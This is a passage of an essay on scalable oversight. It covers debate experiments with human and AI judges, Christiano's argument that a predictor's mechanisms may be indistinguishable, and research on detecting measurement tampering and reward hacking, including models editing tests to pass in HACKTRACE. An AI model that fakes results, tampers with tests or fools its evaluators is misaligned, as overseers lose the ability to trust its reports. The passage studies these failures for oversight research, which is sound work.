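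By 2021 Christiano thought the most severe difficulties would remain even if this went well. He and his colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and speed up science as much as anyone could hope. The predictor still learns differently, by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers in a network a little at a time to reduce its errors. Some knowledge may be much easier to acquire this way than by forming hypotheses that people can follow. Christiano and his colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might cost far more to train, and a company that insisted on explanations would fall behind one that didn't.

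Even if Shah is right that people will reason much better, that may not solve the problem as he expects, because the predictors may improve faster. But Christiano and colleagues argue only that this could happen. For some kinds of knowledge, ordinary science might require fewer resources.

Shah's expectation is more plausible if people don't have to understand everything themselves. In the comments on Christiano's post about strategy-stealing, a reader called riceissa distinguished *understandable* plans from *evaluable* ones, crediting Wei Dai with the idea. A plan is understandable if a person can grasp the reasons for it without help, and evaluable if she can check those reasons by following some procedure with AI assistants. A plan might also be neither.

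Wei Dai added that understanding has to happen in the person's own head, though AI systems may help by answering her questions or giving her lessons. In an evaluation, she might only take part in a procedure that ends in a score. He guessed that Christiano had evaluation with AI help in mind. Christiano replied that he didn't use the terms this way. He regarded "humans with AI help" as one hypothesis about how to find out people's preferences on reflection, not as the definition of those preferences.

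The distinction is useful even if Christiano didn't adopt it. When the police system proposes closing a car park at four, an officer might explain that thieves meet there, and the council would understand the plan. Or one AI adviser could check the burglary records, another could look for legal problems, and a third could argue against the closure. The councillors might then approve it though none of them could explain why it should work. If the procedure is reliable, they would still have a good idea of the result. The subtle theft from the vault is neither understandable nor evaluable, because the owner and all her assistants look at the plan and find nothing wrong.

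### What judges gain from help

Researchers have tested such procedures mostly through debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, ideally exposing each other's mistakes, and a less capable judge decides between them. In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Short debates without full access to the text did not help, and judges who had the same information as the debaters often did about as well alone.

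Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) reported experiments with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions came from ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or consulted a single adviser that argued for one side, and then chose again. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the subject.

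| What the participants did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted one AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then voted in groups, with confident votes counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both improvements were statistically significant. The people who read a debate started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve than those with a single adviser, and they ended only a little above 50 per cent. Discussing the debate in a group added nothing. Of the people who were at least 75 per cent confident after reading a debate, 74 per cent were right, compared with 61.3 per cent of everyone who read one.

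This result gives Shah some support, since AI systems helped people correct false beliefs. The form of the help also matters a great deal, because the single adviser was as capable as the debaters. But a judge who is right 58 per cent of the time is too unreliable to guard a vault. The researchers also already knew the answers to the questions, so a participant with more time could have looked them up.

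Carro and colleagues found no such general benefit for AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. When several copies of the same model discussed a debate, those in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and they switched more often when they had been right. In panels of three, 25.8 per cent of minority judges with the right answer changed it, against 17.7 per cent of those with the wrong answer. Mixing different models reversed this pattern.

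*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles and argued for its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the debate condition, a second copy of the strong model also said whether it agreed, and why. The scores give equal weight to a judge's accuracy on correct solutions and on incorrect ones.

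| Strong model and its judge | Task | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests how an evaluation can fail without anyone noticing. For example, a councillor might hear a confident critic, stop looking at the records, and trust the critic without checking whether the critic is right.

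A single critique produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Kenton and colleagues, who trained a model against a critic instead of only testing one, found that a further round, in which the model answered its critic, made up for a weaker judge. The critic also kept accuracy steadier, which matters because without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

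Debate may not be the best format for the judges who need the most help. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. For one pair of advisers, this beat debate by 6.3 per cent on average when the judge was weakest, but it did slightly worse than debate when the judge was either of two stronger ones. People at the end of Part I would be in the position of the weakest judge, and they would also depend on their advisers not to agree on something false.

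### When the predictor cannot tell

All these methods assume that some AI system knows whether the result is real. Christiano later questioned this assumption in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, using an example from number theory.

Fermat's test is a quick way to check whether a large number *n* is prime. Choose a smaller number *a*, raise it to the power *n*, and divide by *n*. If *n* is prime, the remainder is always *a*. With *a* = 2:

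- 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 2 when divided by 7, so 7 passes.
- 2⁹ = 512, which leaves 8 when divided by 9, so 9 fails.
- 2⁵⁶¹ leaves 2 when divided by 561, so 561 passes.

But 561 isn't prime, since it equals 3 × 11 × 17. It is a Carmichael number, a composite number that passes for every choice of *a*. A number *n* with no repeated prime factors passes for every *a* exactly when *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for each of its prime factors *p*. A prime meets this condition trivially because its only prime factor is itself, while 561 meets it because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

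Someone who knew only Fermat's test might search for a large prime with some unusual further property. If the property is rare among primes and common among Carmichael numbers, the search will probably return a Carmichael number, and nothing in the calculation will show the error. Similarly, a predictor might correctly forecast that the camera will show a diamond, even though no part of its calculations represents whether the diamond will be there. In that case, an honest reporter would have no information to give about whether the diamond will be there.

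In the comments, a reader objected that an AI system could hardly interfere with a camera by a method it didn't know about. Christiano answered that the system could try many actions at random and keep one that passed, which would require only an accurate forecast of how things will look.

If this can happen, neither training a reporter to be honest nor looking inside the network will help, because there is no practical way to tell which of two mechanisms produced the picture. Debate would fail too, though perhaps only by producing systems too weak to compete. The owner would need to know which mechanism produced the picture to learn the result, and no one could tell her.

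The Alignment Research Center hoped that anyone with access to a predictor's calculations could always tell sufficiently different mechanisms apart. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applied this idea to the diamond example. For each plan, the owner would check whether the predictor forecasts seeing a diamond for the usual reason, and would reject the plan if not. Christiano guessed there was about a 20 per cent chance that some general version of this principle is true and strong enough to rule out faked measurements.

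Christiano's low figure was for a sweeping mathematical claim, and it doesn't mean that undetectable fakes are likely. He knew of no pair of clearly different mechanisms that nobody could efficiently tell apart. Even for primes, mathematicians have had better tests since the 1970s. He suggested that if the principle turned out to be false, people might make sensors so robust that faking a result would be harder than achieving it, or that no system could fake one without trying to. A system that was trying to fake a result might after all know what it was doing.

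People can know the results without understanding the methods, but they need to know whether each result was actually achieved or only made to look that way. Someone can cross a bridge without knowing any engineering, as long as she knows it is a bridge and not a painting of one. While people can check results through hospitals, insurers and their own eyes, the two readings describe different failures. Once every source of information depends on machines that people can't follow, losing understanding of the methods leads to losing knowledge of the results, unless somebody finds a way to learn from the machines whether the results are real.

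### Looking for the answer inside the model

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built an experiment from the diamond example. In one of their four datasets, each example is a short computer program in which a protector and a robber act on a simulated vault, and three readings then indicate whether the diamond is still there. The readings are always right in easy programs, but in harder ones all three are sometimes positive even though the diamond is gone.

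The researchers trained models on 5,000 easy programs and 20,000 from a wider mixture, a tenth of which had these false readings, without telling the models which ones. They wanted a detector that gives real successes higher scores than faked ones. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but did worse than models trained on the true answers. The experiment still matches the owner's problem well, because the methods had to work without correct labels for the hard cases. But people had written all the tricks, so none was beyond human understanding.

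Later work suggests that models often contain information that their answers leave out. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Mallen and Belrose in which models sometimes gave wrong answers, but a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could recover the right ones. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model that had to say whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered yes every time, so it was right exactly half the time. A probe of its internal activity still tracked the correct answer with a score of 0.964 out of 1, so the information was lost only at the last step, between the calculation and the answer.

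In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers altered 19 models' answers while the models were still writing them. Every model then assigned lower probabilities to the words in its own text. But almost none could report what had happened, and those that mentioned something odd attributed it to a typing error or a joke. Asking a model directly may therefore fail even if it has the information and no reason to hide it.

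These results are evidence against the worst case, at least for today's models, because the difference between true and false can be detected inside them. They also suggest that the owner of the vault couldn't rely on simply asking the model, and would need something like a probe trained on cases with known answers.

The most impressive detector so far had plenty of examples to learn from. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 attempts by a small model, Qwen3-8B, to solve programming problems. The model could pass by writing a correct program or by taking a shortcut, such as interfering with the tests. The detector combined the model's internal activity with simple features of the finished files. On problems it had not seen, it scored 0.997 at ranking shortcuts above honest attempts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When *HACKTRACE* used a detector of this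 kind to penalise shortcuts during further training, the share of passing solutions that used shortcuts fell from 82–91 per cent to 1–5 per cent. The detector also remained accurate as the model changed.

The team trained some detectors to recognise only shortcuts that had succeeded, and others to recognise any attempt at one. On problems where the model could edit the tests, detectors trained to recognise only successes scored between 0.133 and 0.650 at spotting attempts, so some did much worse than guessing. Those trained to recognise any attempt scored between 0.962 and 0.998. Knowing what failed attempts look like seems to help a great deal in catching a system that will one day succeed at faking a result.

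However, the labels came mainly from another AI model, GPT-5.4, which had access to the original tests, the final files and the results of hidden tests. On the problems with editable tests, 98.2 per cent of the shortcuts involved changing those tests, which anyone could discover by comparing the files. The detector may have learned to recognise cheating, or to predict what GPT-5.4 would label as cheating, much as the human simulator predicts what a person would believe. It would have scored about equally well either way. Telling the two apart would require shortcuts that GPT-5.4 mislabelled but the researchers could identify.
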